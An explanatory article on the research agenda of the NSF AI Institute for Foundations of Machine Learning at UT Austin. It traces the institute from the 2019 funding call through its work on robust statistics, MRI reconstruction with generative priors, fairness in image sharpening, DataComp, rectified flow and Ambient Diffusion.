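# The research agenda of the NSF AI Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning

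## What the National Science Foundation asked for, and who answered (2019 to 2020)

The Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML) is a group of American researchers who study the mathematics of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by working through data. The University of Texas at Austin leads it, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), the main non-military federal funder of basic AI research, pays for it. Adam Klivans, a computer scientist at Texas, has directed it from the start. UT Austin (2020) announced the institute on 26 August 2020 with three founding partners: the University of Washington, Wichita State University and Microsoft Research. NSF first awarded it $20 million over five years and renewed the award in 2025.

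### How a machine learns to read a cheque

Gibson introduced NSF's institutes to the public in *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers* with examples that included a phone app that reads a photographed cheque. The app is a product of machine learning. Engineers collect thousands of images of digits, each labelled with the right answer, rather than writing down what a handwritten 7 looks like. A computer then adjusts the numbers inside a model (usually a neural network, which is many layers of simple calculations) until the model's answers mostly match the labels. These images are the training data. The engineers hold back other images as test data, because a model could memorise every training image and still fail on new cheques. A model generalises if it does well on images it was not trained on.

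To make this exact, theorists assume that every image comes from a distribution, a pattern of probabilities that fixes how often each digit and each style of writing turns up. Write $D$ for the distribution, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct digit and $f$ for the model. The bank cares about the true error,

$$\mathrm{err}_D(f) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[\,f(x)\neq y\,],$$

which is the chance that the model misreads a fresh image from $D$. Nobody can observe that number directly. During training, engineers see only the share of mistakes on the images they happen to have, and a theory of generalisation tries to prove that the two numbers lie close together. For large neural networks the classical proofs give little comfort, since such networks have enough adjustable numbers to memorise their training data, and yet they often generalise well. Gibson put explaining successes that conventional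 statistics does not predict among the new institute's tasks.

All of this assumes that $D$ stays the same. Suppose the bank starts to serve a country where people cross their 7s and write 1 with a long upstroke. The app now receives images from a different distribution $D'$, and $\mathrm{err}_{D'}(f)$ may be far larger than $\mathrm{err}_D(f)$ even though the model hasn't changed. This change in the data is called distribution shift, and a good test score can't reveal it because the test images also came from $D$.

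The cheque reader turns an image into a digit. A generative model learns the distribution of the images and produces new samples from it, in this case new images of handwritten digits. To build one kind, the diffusion model, engineers add random noise to real images until only static remains, and train a network to remove the noise a little at a time. To make a new digit, the computer starts from static and applies the network repeatedly until a digit emerges.

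### The call of October 2019

On 8 October 2019 NSF and four other federal bodies invited universities and non-profit organisations to propose AI research institutes. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019) offered $16 million to $20 million for each institute over four or five years, with proposals due by 28 January 2020.

Every institute had to combine foundational and use-inspired research. NSF defined foundational research as developing theory and methods that do not depend on any one field of application. Use-inspired research is also basic research, but scientists conduct it in a particular field to advance both AI and that field. NSF chose "use-inspired" over "applied" to exclude projects that only apply a known technique to a new problem. It gave neural networks as an example. Foundational work on tasks such as character recognition led to deep neural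 networks. Researchers working between machine learning and linguistics later developed recurrent networks, which process text or speech in sequence, and this work changed language technology. Ideally, lessons from an application would also feed back into general theory.

Applicants also had to choose at least one of six themes. Four were specific to one field (agriculture, education, chemistry or physics). The other two, "Trustworthy AI" and "Foundations of Machine Learning", applied across fields.

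Under "Trustworthy AI", NSF wanted reliability, explanation, privacy and freedom from harmful bias. It was most exacting about reliability. The usual practice of reporting a score on a fixed set of test problems was not enough. Mission-critical uses might need formal worst-case guarantees, and in safety-critical uses any probabilistic guarantee had to have a precise meaning. The reason is that an algorithm that copes with random noise can still fail against an attacker. A smudge on a cheque lands at random, but a forger can look for a small mark that makes the model read a 1 as a 7.

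NSF also wanted systems to give users reasons and a measure of confidence, in terms the users understand, and to avoid leaking personal information about people in the training data. On bias, it wanted researchers to define fairness in algorithmic decisions and work out where it is achievable and where it is provably impossible. NSF added that trustworthy AI "will require both technological advances and the development of policies" for governing the technology, so an institute under this theme should include a component on governance and ethics.

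"Foundations of Machine Learning" began from a complaint. The field, NSF wrote, "remains as much an art as a science": researchers typically justified new models by intuition and by the fact that they worked. NSF wanted general, rigorous principles, and it offered seven groups of questions, of which an institute could take up some or all:

- Why, and under what conditions, does each successful method work, and could one theory cover several of them?
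- How can a learner tell causes from mere correlations?
- Can the symbols of older AI be combined with the numerical vectors of deep learning?
- What does learning mean when several agents learn at once, some of them perhaps hostile?
- How should researchers compare methods on criteria other than accuracy, such as the time or the data they need?
- What principles govern the design of deep networks?
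- How can a learner use prior knowledge, as when a few of Newton's equations replace a mass of measurements?

NSF asked researchers to study applications only insofar as they led to general results. The disciplines it had in mind were AI, statistics, theoretical computer science, mathematics and information theory. It did not ask for a component on governance or ethics.

The two themes overlap on reliability. A proof that a model's errors under attack stay within some limit would have suited either. But none of the foundations theme's seven questions concerns privacy, bias or explanations for users, so if better theory makes machine learning more trustworthy, it would do so mainly by improving reliability. NSF also said that trustworthiness requires more than technical progress.

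### A head start in Texas

The call fit work the Texas group was already doing. On 1 October 2019, a week before NSF posted it, funding began for a smaller institute at Austin on the foundations of data science. NSF funded the institute through TRIPODS (Transdisciplinary Research in Principles of Data Science), a programme for joint work by computer scientists, mathematicians, statisticians and engineers. Klivans led it with Sujay Sanghavi, Purnamrita Sarkar and Rachel Ward. UT Austin put the award at $1.5 million over three years. Grantome, a database of public grants, lists a total of $1,016,509 for the award (number 1934932), perhaps because NSF had not yet committed the whole sum.

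This institute had three themes:

- an algorithmic theory of deep learning, with provable methods for training networks and for choosing hyperparameters (the settings that engineers fix before training starts);
- robustness, both to accidental errors in data and to deliberate manipulation;
- statistical inference with graph algorithms, where a graph is a set of points and the links between them.

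The first two reappear among the four thrusts of 2020. The later award abstract does not mention graph algorithms, which the group had planned to use on brain networks, in part to look for signs of Alzheimer's disease or autism.

In 2019, Klivans described the problem almost as NSF did. He told UT Austin that deciding how to set a model's parameters "is more of an art than a science", with no good mathematics to guide the choice. He also said that robust models would be key to the wide deployment of machine learning, an early version of the argument that theory would lead to trust. Sanghavi argued more pointedly that most applications cannot supply the vast, flawless training data that current methods rely on, and that once people use the models for high-stakes purposes, others will attack them.

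### The award and the duties that came with it

NSF funded five institutes in August 2020 at $20 million each, and the Department of Agriculture funded two more. The Computing Research Association's *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* (2020) reproduces NSF's press release. The Texas institute has the exact title of the foundations theme, while a weather and oceanography institute led by the University of Oklahoma has "Trustworthy AI" in its title.

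This match is based on the names, because the press release does not give the theme of each proposal and NSF let applicants list more than one. But James Donlon, the programme's director at NSF, made the same distinction in AI Magazine's *NSF's National AI Institutes* (2024). He counted two institutes with a specific charter for trustworthy AI, Oklahoma's and a later one at the University of Maryland, and placed IFML under long-term research on what AI can and cannot do in theory. NSF did not offer the foundations theme again in the next round. Its follow-up call, *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2020), posted on the day of the Texas announcement, continued only the themes on education and agriculture.

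So IFML had no obligation to run a governance programme, but NSF did require every institute proposal to include an Ethics Plan of up to one page, covering ethics training for all staff, responsible conduct of research and intellectual property. These topics mostly concern how scientists treat one another and their results. NSF only "encouraged" applicants to discuss the wider ethics of AI. Continued funding depended on a yearly review that was to emphasise research quality, education, broader participation and knowledge transfer, a list that did not include safety or ethics.

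Later statements are broader. Donlon wrote in AI Magazine that each institute keeps its Ethics Plan up to date, partly to guide research on social and ethical risks, and that all institutes must attend to safety and security "as appropriate to research". After NSF announced the Texas award, Congress also passed the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. According to the National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), the law requires AI institutes to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of their research. These requirements only loosely define how much of this a theory institute must do, and in what form.

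The case for IFML also presented safety as an expected benefit of the theory. Gibson wrote that the institute's work would underpin "safer and more reliable AI applications such as self-driving cars", and that reliable algorithms for safety-critical uses needed new theories. The institute itself promised less. Its award abstract, of which Grantome has a copy, describes the short-term gain as less trial and error in building models, and the long-term gain as new algorithms that make training and testing faster and more robust. IFML cited interior-point methods as a precedent in a proposal for a working group at the Santa Fe Institute. These are fast procedures for linear programs, which seek the best value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, and they went on to influence nearly every part of optimisation. They are a good precedent for the claim that theory can change practice, but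 they offer little evidence about trust, since their main benefit was speed.

Texas gave the institute a permanent home in a new Machine Learning Laboratory, which Klivans also directed. Alex Dimakis, an electrical engineer, was the institute's co-director. According to UT Austin, Facebook, Netflix, YouTube, Dell Technologies and the city of Austin agreed to put the research into practice. Sources differ on the role of Microsoft Research. The award abstract describes it as a full partner, and AI Institutes' *IFML*, a page of the network that connects the institutes, includes it among the organisations that receive part of the grant from Texas. NSF's *National AI Research Institutes* (2023), however, lists it as a collaborator, along with Google and Stanford, and lists the recipients of grant money as Washington, Wichita State and two units of the University of Texas. NSF's list is probably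 more reliable on where the money went, because NSF funded the institute.

### Who was to take part

NSF wanted its institutes to train new researchers and to draw in groups under-represented in science and engineering. According to the abstract on Grantome, the institute planned enrichment programmes for high school teachers and students in underserved communities, undergraduate research across several majors, and an online master's degree for working professionals. It also promised to "dramatically increase the number of women in AI".

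For that last aim, University of Washington's *New NSF AI Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning* describes Project 40×24, which aimed for women to make up at least 40% of the field by 2024. Jamie Morgenstern, a Washington computer scientist who studies the social effects of machine learning, was to lead it. The target was very ambitious for one institute because it covered the whole field, not just the institute's own students and staff, and left less than five years to reach it. The announcement contains no starting figure or definition of "the field", which could mean students, published authors or people in AI jobs. Without those, it would be hard to say in 2024 whether the project had succeeded, or how much of any change was due to the institute.

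## The first agenda and its early results (2020 to 2022)

The institute divided its research into four main areas, or "thrusts", in its award abstract on Grantome. The first was algorithms for deep learning. To train a neural network, a computer calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's numbers would alter its error, moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Engineers still choose the size of the steps and the layout of the network largely by trying many settings. The institute wanted provably efficient methods for both training networks and choosing these settings.

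"Learning with dynamic data" dealt with datasets that keep changing, including through tampering. The institute wanted models that could cope with such changes during and after training. It emphasized robust statistics, methods of estimation that stay accurate when part of the data is corrupted. Statisticians already had robust estimators that were good in theory, but many seemed to take impossibly long to compute, so the institute sought fast algorithms with guarantees.

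Under "exploiting structure in data", the institute asked what makes real data easier to learn from than arbitrary data. Older theory often assumed sparsity, meaning that a few numbers can describe each image or signal. That assumption fits modern training sets poorly, so the institute proposed letting a deep network learn the structure instead. It hoped the structure in data would also help explain why networks large enough to memorise their training data still generalise.

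The last thrust, "optimising real-world objectives", addressed the fact that standard training treats all mistakes alike. A vision system may need to tell some pairs of objects apart much more reliably than others, and a robot should put safety limits ahead of speed. The institute planned to express such requirements with programming languages and formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a program meets its specification), and to adjust objectives in response to human feedback.

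Three applied projects were to test the promise of less trial and error in the short term and faster, more robust methods in the longer term. The video project would redesign the whole chain from compression to recognition with industrial partners. The imaging project would reconstruct pictures from incomplete measurements, especially in medicine. The navigation project would work on safe autonomous transport in unstructured surroundings and settle policy questions with local governments. The institute later highlighted narrower work. In *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning (IFML)*, a 2024 article, Klivans, Dimakis and colleagues described SoundSpaces, a simulator in which virtual agents learn to move through scanned buildings by sight and sound, but reported nothing on traffic or local policy.

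The imaging project has the clearest line from theory to use, and it draws on the second and third thrusts.

### Averages that survive bad data

Suppose 1,000 readings cluster around a true value of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and someone replaces 50 of them with the value 100. The mean rises to about 5. The median, the middle reading in order of size, rises only to about 0.066, because it moves about 25 places among closely spaced good readings.

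If each reading consists of 10,000 numbers, like the pixels of a small image, and each number has a standard deviation of 1, a typical good reading lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$ from the true mean. An attacker can move 5% of the readings to the point where every number is 1. No simple check detects this, because that point is also at distance 100 and a value of 1 is ordinary in any single position. The mean moves by 0.05 in every position, for a total distance of 5. Taking the median of each position separately is even less accurate, because it moves by 0.066 in every position, for a total distance of 6.6.

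Diakonikolas and Kane explained in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) that most natural extensions of the median share this flaw. Their error can grow in proportion to $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the corrupt share of the data and $d$ is the number of values in each reading. An extension by the statistician John Tukey avoids the flaw by checking every direction in space, but computing it is NP-hard, which makes it infeasible in practice for large $d$.

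The solution relies on the fact that outliers can move the mean far only if they pull in the same direction. If a share $\epsilon$ of the points moves the mean by $\delta$, those points must lie about $\delta/\epsilon$ out in that direction on average, so they add roughly $\delta^2/\epsilon$ to the variance there. In the example this is $25/0.05 = 500$, where clean data would have a variance of 1. Standard linear algebra finds the direction of greatest variance quickly, which gives the following procedure, called filtering:

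1. Find the direction in which the data vary most.
2. If the variance there is about what clean data would show, stop and report the mean.
3. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along that direction.
4. Remove points with high scores, using a random cut-off, and start again.

The filter discards some good points, but its cut-off ensures that it removes more bad ones on average. Outliers scattered in random directions may survive, but they do little harm because their effects on the estimate cancel. For data with thin tails and a known spread, the final error is of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$, however large $d$ is. No method can reduce the error below the order of $\epsilon$, even with unlimited data. The filter needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ readings, or about four million in this example if one ignores constants.

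This work on robust estimation predates the institute. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gave the first fast algorithms whose error does not grow with the dimension $d$, and *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) showed that the filter works with much less data than previously known.

The institute's members extended the technique in *Robust and differentially private mean estimation* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2021), which combined it with differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. This guarantee alone doesn't stop attackers, because many corrupt records can together change the result substantially. The filter is also hard to make private, because it passes a set of surviving points from one round to the next, and changing one record can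 alter which points survive. The paper's algorithm, PRIME, releases only noisy summaries, such as the mean and the direction of greatest variance. It was the first fast method to offer both robustness and privacy for a wide range of distributions.

The algorithm needs more data because the part of the requirement that comes from privacy grows as $d^{3/2}$ rather than $d$, a factor of 100 when $d$ is 10,000. Liu and colleagues also found an algorithm that avoids this increase but is too slow to be practical, which shows that there is no basic conflict between privacy and robustness. They left open whether a fast algorithm could do the same.

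### A learned prior for missing measurements

In an inverse problem, a researcher knows how an instrument produces measurements and wants to recover the object behind them. In the simplest case

$$y = Ax + w,$$

where $x$ is the unknown image, $A$ describes the instrument, $w$ is noise and $y$ is the measurement. If $y$ contains fewer numbers than $x$, many different images fit it equally well, and something else has to decide between them. Bayes' rule shows how:

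$$p(x\mid y) \propto p(y\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The first factor on the right describes how well an image fits the measurements, and it comes from the physics of the instrument. The second, the prior, is the probability of the image before any measurements. A generative model trained on many ordinary images can supply it. Because the two factors are separate, a change in the instrument alters $A$ but does not require a new model.

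Dimakis, Jalal and two colleagues introduced generative models as priors in 2017. For the same accuracy, their method needed 5 to 10 times fewer measurements than a standard method based on sparsity. With the institute's support, Jalal, Dimakis and colleagues (2020) addressed corrupt measurements in *Robust Compressed Sensing using Generative Models*. The 2017 method failed badly on such measurements. Its failures were also hard to notice, because a good generative model produces a realistic picture even when it is the wrong one, whereas earlier methods tend to fail visibly.

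Their remedy splits the measurements into batches, compares candidate images by how well they fit each batch, and uses the median comparison, so a few bad batches cannot decide the result. They proved that the error stays on the scale of the ordinary noise if the share of corrupt measurements is small enough. The proof assumes that the computer finds a nearly optimal candidate, which they had no guarantee it would do. The method still did well in tests on images of digits and celebrity faces.

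The MRI and fairness papers that followed use posterior sampling, which draws an image at random from $p(x\mid y)$ instead of choosing the most probable one. Posterior sampling is nearly as accurate as any other method, and the proof is short. Suppose some method produces an image within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the true image with probability $1-\delta$. Given the measurements, the sampled image has the same distribution as the true one, so it is also within $\varepsilon$ of that method's image with probability $1-\delta$. The sampled and true images are therefore at most $2\varepsilon$ apart with probability at least $1-2\delta$. This holds for any instrument and any measure of distance, provided that the prior is correct.

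### Faster MRI scans

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is slow because the scanner collects an image's spatial frequencies a few at a time. Skipping three quarters of them makes a scan about four times faster, but the image must then be reconstructed from incomplete measurements, which is an inverse problem. Many deep-learning systems solve it end to end by training a network to turn measurements directly into images for one body part and one pattern of skipped frequencies. They work very well under those conditions but can degrade badly when either the body part or the pattern changes.

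Jalal, Arvinte and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Compressed Sensing MRI with Deep Generative Priors*, trained a generative model on 14,539 slices from brain scans, without telling it anything about how a scanner skips frequencies. To reconstruct an image, the computer starts from noise and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta_t\,(s_t + g_t) + \sqrt{2\eta_t}\,z_t .$$

Here $s_t$ is the output of the trained network, which points towards more probable images at the current noise level. The correction $g_t = A^{*}(y-Ax_t)/(\sigma^2+\gamma_t^2)$ uses $A^{*}$, the conjugate transpose of $A$, to convert the image's disagreement with the measurements into a change to the image. The correction starts weak and grows stronger as $\gamma_t$ shrinks towards zero ($\sigma$ is the scanner's own noise). The last term, with $z_t$, adds fresh randomness so that the process draws a sample rather than converging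 on a single image. The step size is $\eta_t$.

The researchers took complete scans, deleted measurements and compared the reconstructions with the originals. On brain scans with the familiar vertical sampling pattern, two end-to-end networks scored better on structural similarity at the threefold and sixfold speeds they were trained for. The new method had lower pixel-level error at those speeds and outperformed them at higher speeds. When the researchers changed the sampling pattern to horizontal, the new method's reconstructions kept their quality, while one of the end-to-end networks, E2E-VarNet, produced visible artefacts.

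They then tested the method on body parts that the model had never seen. On abdominal scans, E2E-VarNet lost much of its accuracy, while the new method, the other end-to-end network (MoDL) and a classical method based on sparsity kept their accuracy. Knees were hardest for every method, and the new one did best at two- and fourfold acceleration. From 48 samples of one knee scan, the researchers computed how much each pixel varied. The variation matched the real errors well, and the average image still showed a torn meniscus, although the model had trained only on brains. In a small blind comparison, two radiologists and an imaging researcher ranked the new method best for knees and level with the others for brains and abdomens.

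The theory covers less than the experiments. Jalal and colleagues proved that posterior sampling still works when the prior is badly mismatched. If the model gives images like abdominal scans only a one-in-a-million chance, the number of extra measurements needed is a constant times the natural logarithm of a million, which is about 14. But the proof requires random Gaussian measurements, and an MRI scanner measures frequencies. The researchers showed that no such theorem can hold in general for frequency measurements, because they may carry no information about the part of the image that matters. The success on knees and abdomens is therefore an experimental finding, and no proof assures a hospital that the method will work on other unfamiliar scans.

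Speed was also a practical obstacle. Reconstructing a high-resolution brain scan took 16 minutes on one graphics card, compared with seconds for an end-to-end network. The researchers wanted a more detailed study with radiologists before any clinical use.

Levac, Kumar and colleagues (2022) later addressed patient movement in *Accelerated Motion Correction with Deep Generative Diffusion Models* by treating it as a second unknown, alongside the image. Turning the head rotates the measured frequencies, and shifting it changes their phases predictably. The computer can therefore adjust its estimates of the image and the movement together until both fit the data.

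They simulated movement on 100 brain images. In one typical case, at fourfold acceleration, the new method had a relative error of 0.085, compared with 0.298 for posterior sampling that assumed a still patient and 0.376 for an end-to-end network trained on a different acceleration. The advantage was smaller with another scanning pattern, PROPELLER. At threefold acceleration, the new method had an error of 0.10 to 0.11, compared with 0.12 for a simple reconstruction that was given the true movement. The simulation also used the same equations as the reconstruction, which favours any method built on them. The only test without simulated movement used a single slice from a volunteer who moved on purpose during a threefold accelerated scan. The method removed the visible artefacts, even though its training data came from different scanners.

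Klivans and colleagues credited a 2023 conference paper by Levac, Jalal and Tamir with scans 4 to 12 times faster at high image quality. The longer account of that work reports tests only at three-, four- and fivefold acceleration, so it doesn't support speedups above fivefold.

Researchers were still studying these methods in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 award abstract, as copied by HigherGov, a database of government awards, still lists inverse problems and medical imaging on the institute's agenda. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) cites the 2021 MRI paper, and *Unified Motion Correction and Reconstruction for Accelerated Zero Echo Time MRI* (2026) cites the work on motion. UT Austin described the institute in 2025 as using its algorithms "to deploy more robust MRI in clinical health settings", but this describes a purpose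 and does not show that hospitals use the method.

### The blurred photograph of Barack Obama

NSF had put harmful bias under its "Trustworthy AI" theme, but the institute came to the subject through image reconstruction. In 2020 someone gave a low-resolution photograph of Barack Obama to PULSE, a program that sharpens images of faces, and it produced a picture of a white man. PULSE searches a generative model for a face that matches the low-resolution input. The model had been trained mostly on white faces, and many researchers blamed the training data alone.

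Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* that the reconstruction method makes the bias worse. Klivans and colleagues illustrated this with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants to guess right as often as possible will always call heads, which turns a 60% bias into 100%. Posterior sampling amounts to calling heads at random 60% of the time. This guesser is right on 52% of tosses instead of 60%, but the two kinds of error are equally common, with heads called tails on 24% of tosses and tails called heads on another 24%.

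The same balance holds for images. Given a blurred input, the true image and the sampled one have the same distribution, so swapping them changes nothing. Posterior sampling therefore turns cats into dogs as often as dogs into cats, if the model has learned the right distribution. The researchers checked this with a model trained on 80% dogs and 20% cats, using images of 500 dogs and 125 cats shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. PULSE got 101 cats and 10 dogs wrong. Posterior sampling got 70 cats and 59 dogs wrong, so its errors were far more even, though it made 18 more in total.

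Fairness can mean spreading errors evenly across groups. It can also mean that people in every group have the same chance of being reconstructed as members of their own group. Jalal and colleagues proved that when people disagree about how to define the groups, meeting this second definition under one grouping can make it impossible to meet under another. Suppose a program sometimes turns a South Asian face into an East Asian one. This is an error if the two groups count separately and a success if both count as Asian. Asian people as a whole then have a higher success rate than the two subgroups, so the rates cannot all equal the rate for white people. Only perfect reconstruction could satisfy the definition for every possible grouping.

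The researchers proposed a different standard, under which the output for each blurred input should be as likely to belong to a given group as the original was. Posterior sampling is the only method that meets this standard for all groupings at once, and it does so without knowing what the groups are.

Under this standard, minorities have higher error rates, because the same number of errors is a larger share of a smaller group. In the test with 8-by-8 images, posterior sampling got 56% of the cats wrong and 12% of the dogs. Reweighting the training distribution can equalise the rates, but someone must then choose and label the groups. The standard also doesn't cover image quality, so a program could meet it while producing consistently poorer pictures for one group.

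Posterior sampling also assumes that the training data reflects the population the model is used on. In the test, cats and dogs appeared in the same proportions as in training. If a model is trained on mostly white faces and then used on a more varied population, its samples will still skew towards white faces when the input is ambiguous.

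## The turn to generative models (2022 to early 2025)

In July 2023, seven months after the release of ChatGPT, the institute's leaders submitted an article about their work to AI Magazine, which published it the following year. In it, Klivans and colleagues wrote that AI had just seen breakthroughs on topics "at the heart of IFML's agenda". They named foundation models (large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks), large language models, fine-tuning (training an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task) and diffusion.

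The titles of the four 2020 thrusts contain none of these words. UT Austin's launch notice of August 2020, still in its news list *Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning*, described machine learning as a way for systems to "acquire knowledge and make predictions" and did not mention generating anything.

Part of the difference is vocabulary, since researchers at Stanford coined "foundation model" only in 2021. The first agenda also included precursors to diffusion. The thrust on structure in data proposed letting a deep network learn the structure, and the 2021 MRI method already started from noise and refined it with a trained network. The claim is weakest for language models. None of the article's four research highlights (fairness in imaging, proteins, navigation by sound and sight, and MRI) concerns language. However, NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes*,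 a booklet on the whole programme, credits the institute with MAUVE, a metric for evaluating language models.

The institute added protein engineering to its applied projects. This work built on an earlier model by Daniel Diaz, a postdoctoral researcher there.

NSF adopted and expanded the new description. Its booklet calls the institute "the foremost academic center" for the algorithms and data sets behind generative AI, but does not compare it with any other centre.

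### A contest over data

NSF also credits the institute with data sets of images and text that power the image generators DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. The institute's best-known data set can't be among them, because it appeared in April 2023 and both generators came out in 2022. That data set came from a contest with an unusual design.

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) introduced a contest in which competitors chose the training data, while the model, training code and computing budget were fixed. Most machine learning contests fix the data and let researchers compete with new models. The model was CLIP, which OpenAI had introduced in 2021. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a caption. Training moves the two lists closer together when the image and caption match, and further apart when they don't. To classify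 a photograph, the computer compares it with a caption for each possible answer and picks the closest. The contest used OpenCLIP, open-source training code for such models that several of the same researchers had helped write.

Competitors started with 12.8 billion image-caption pairs from the web and chose which to keep. In a second track, they could bring their own data. The organisers' code then trained a model on each resulting data set and scored it on 38 tests. Every model was trained on the same total number of examples, so smaller data sets were repeated more often. The contest had four sizes, and a single training run took between 4 and about 40,000 hours of graphics processor time.

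The organisers' own filters set the first scores. One kept the 30% of pairs whose image and caption an existing CLIP model judged most similar. Another kept images that resembled those in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. At the largest size the results were:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
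| Rule used for LAION-2B, an earlier public data set | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Image and caption most similar | 3.8 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Most similar, and resembling ImageNet | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The best filter removed almost nine tenths of the data and raised ImageNet accuracy by 6.9 points compared with using all of it. Random subsets brought no such gain, so the improvement came from the choice of image-text pairs rather than their number. OpenAI's CLIP model, with the same design and amount of computation, had reached 75.5% on ImageNet.

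The headline figure somewhat overstates the method's general benefit, since a filter that selects images like ImageNet's should improve results on ImageNet. Across all 38 tests, the gain was 4.2 points. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 67.9% on tests that change the style or source of ImageNet's pictures, a more direct test of how models handle distribution shift. Gadre and colleagues also found demographic biases when their models classified faces, and some of the outside data they tried could make misclassification more likely.

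DataComp serves the promise of 2020 by making trial and error cheaper, though it contains no theorem explaining why one filter beats another. The ranking of filters at one size largely predicted their ranking at others (with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90), so a group with little money can test an idea on a small pool first. The smallest contest was a partial exception, where the eventual winner did worse than the similarity filter alone.

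The institute was one of many contributors. The paper has 34 authors from 13 organisations, including a large group at the University of Washington and three at UT Austin, and it acknowledges the institute's award alongside other grants and gifts. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, and a German supercomputing centre supplied computing time. Later in 2023, researchers at Apple and the University of Washington got better results than the paper's filters by training a network to do the filtering. In 2024, many of the original contributors reused the contest's design for the text that trains language models, under the name DataComp-LM.

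### Straight lines from noise to images

Diffusion models are slow because they must run a neural network many times to turn random noise into an image. Liu, Gong and Liu (2022) proposed a more direct route from noise to image, called rectified flow, in *Flow Straight and Fast*.

Think of an image as a point in a space with one coordinate for each pixel value. Draw a point of pure noise, $X_0$, and a training image, $X_1$, at random, and join them with a straight line. A point that travels along the line at constant speed has the velocity $X_1-X_0$ and is at $X_t = tX_1 + (1-t)X_0$ at time $t$. A network $v$ receives only the position and the time, and learns to predict the velocity by minimising

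$$\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\,\big\|(X_1-X_0)-v(X_t,t)\big\|^2\,dt .$$

To make a new image, the computer starts from fresh noise, moves it a short way at the velocity the network gives, then runs the network again at the new position.

Lines from different pairs can cross at a point in different directions. Under squared error, the best prediction at that point is their average direction, so the trained model's paths bend where the original lines cross. Liu and colleagues proved that these bent paths still carry the distribution of noise exactly onto the distribution of images, provided the network reaches the true minimum.

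The computer has to follow the bends in small steps, which is slow. A single full step from time 0 fails completely, because it always lands on $\mathbb{E}[X_1]$, the average of all the training images. The noise at time 0 carries no information about which image it was paired with, so the best prediction at a point $x$ is $\mathbb{E}[X_1]-x$, and adding this to $x$ gives $\mathbb{E}[X_1]$.

The remedy is to train a second flow on new pairs, each made of a noise point and the image the first flow produced from it. Each noise point is now paired with only one image, so few lines cross and the paths are nearly straight. Liu and colleagues call this step reflow and proved that repeating it drives a measure of curvature towards zero.

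They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones; lower scores are better. With a single step, the first flow scored 378 and the second 12.21. Training another network to reproduce the second flow's result in one step lowered the score to 4.85. With 127 steps, the first flow scored 2.58, close to the 2.55 that a conventional diffusion model reached in 2,000 steps.

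Each new flow is trained on the previous flow's output and inherits its errors, so with no limit on the number of steps, repeated straightening worsened the score from 2.58 to 3.36 and then 3.96. StyleGAN-XL, a generator of an older type, had also achieved a better one-step score than the straightened flows, at 1.85.

Developers of the next generation of image models adopted the idea. Stability AI put "rectified flow" in the title of its 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3, and Black Forest Labs describes its Flux models as rectified flow transformers. Other groups share credit for the general approach because they published closely related methods at about the same time. Researchers at the institute later cited those methods together with rectified flow under the name "flow matching".

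Rectified flow's link to the institute is weaker than its link to the products. All three inventors worked at UT Austin, but their 2022 paper does not acknowledge the NSF award. NSF AIVO (2025), the organisation that connects NSF's institutes, wrote that the institute's diffusion work is "a key technology behind major Google products" and powers models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, neither of which is Google's. UT Austin similarly wrote in 2025 that teams at Google had put a new institute framework for diffusion models into several production pipelines. Neither account names the method, so they do not establish that Google uses rectified flow. Rectified flow is almost certainly what connects the institute to Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux, however, so NSF AIVO's account supports treating it as the institute's work.

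### Training on damaged pictures

A generative model can reproduce its training images almost exactly, which is a serious problem if they are medical scans or belong to someone else. NSF had listed leaks of personal information under "Trustworthy AI" in 2019. The institute began studying this problem, as it had fairness, through research on image reconstruction.

In *Ambient Diffusion*, Daras, Shah and colleagues (2023) trained models without any intact images. If each training photograph has lost 80% of its pixels, a network scored only on the pixels it receives could fill the gaps with anything. The researchers therefore hide a few more pixels, typically a tenth of those that remain, and score the network on every pixel they still know, including the ones they have just hidden. Because the network can't distinguish these from the pixels that were already missing, it has to predict both.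 Daras and colleagues compare it to a student who has to answer every exam question because they don't know which ones the teacher will mark.

Write $A$ for the original deletion, $\tilde A$ for the deletion after the extra pixels have gone, $x_0$ for the intact image, $x_t$ for the same image with noise added, and $h$ for the network. Apart from a constant factor, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|A\,\big(h(\tilde A,\tilde A x_t,t)-x_0\big)\big\|^2 .$$

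The researchers proved that minimizing the loss gives the best possible guess at the whole image from the visible part, as long as every pixel has some chance of being scored. The extra deletion can be arbitrarily small, but not zero.

Generating a new image requires a further step that the proof doesn't cover. A diffusion model needs the best guess based on the whole noisy image, but this network was trained to guess from only part of one. Daras and colleagues used the guess from the partial image instead and found that it worked well in practice.

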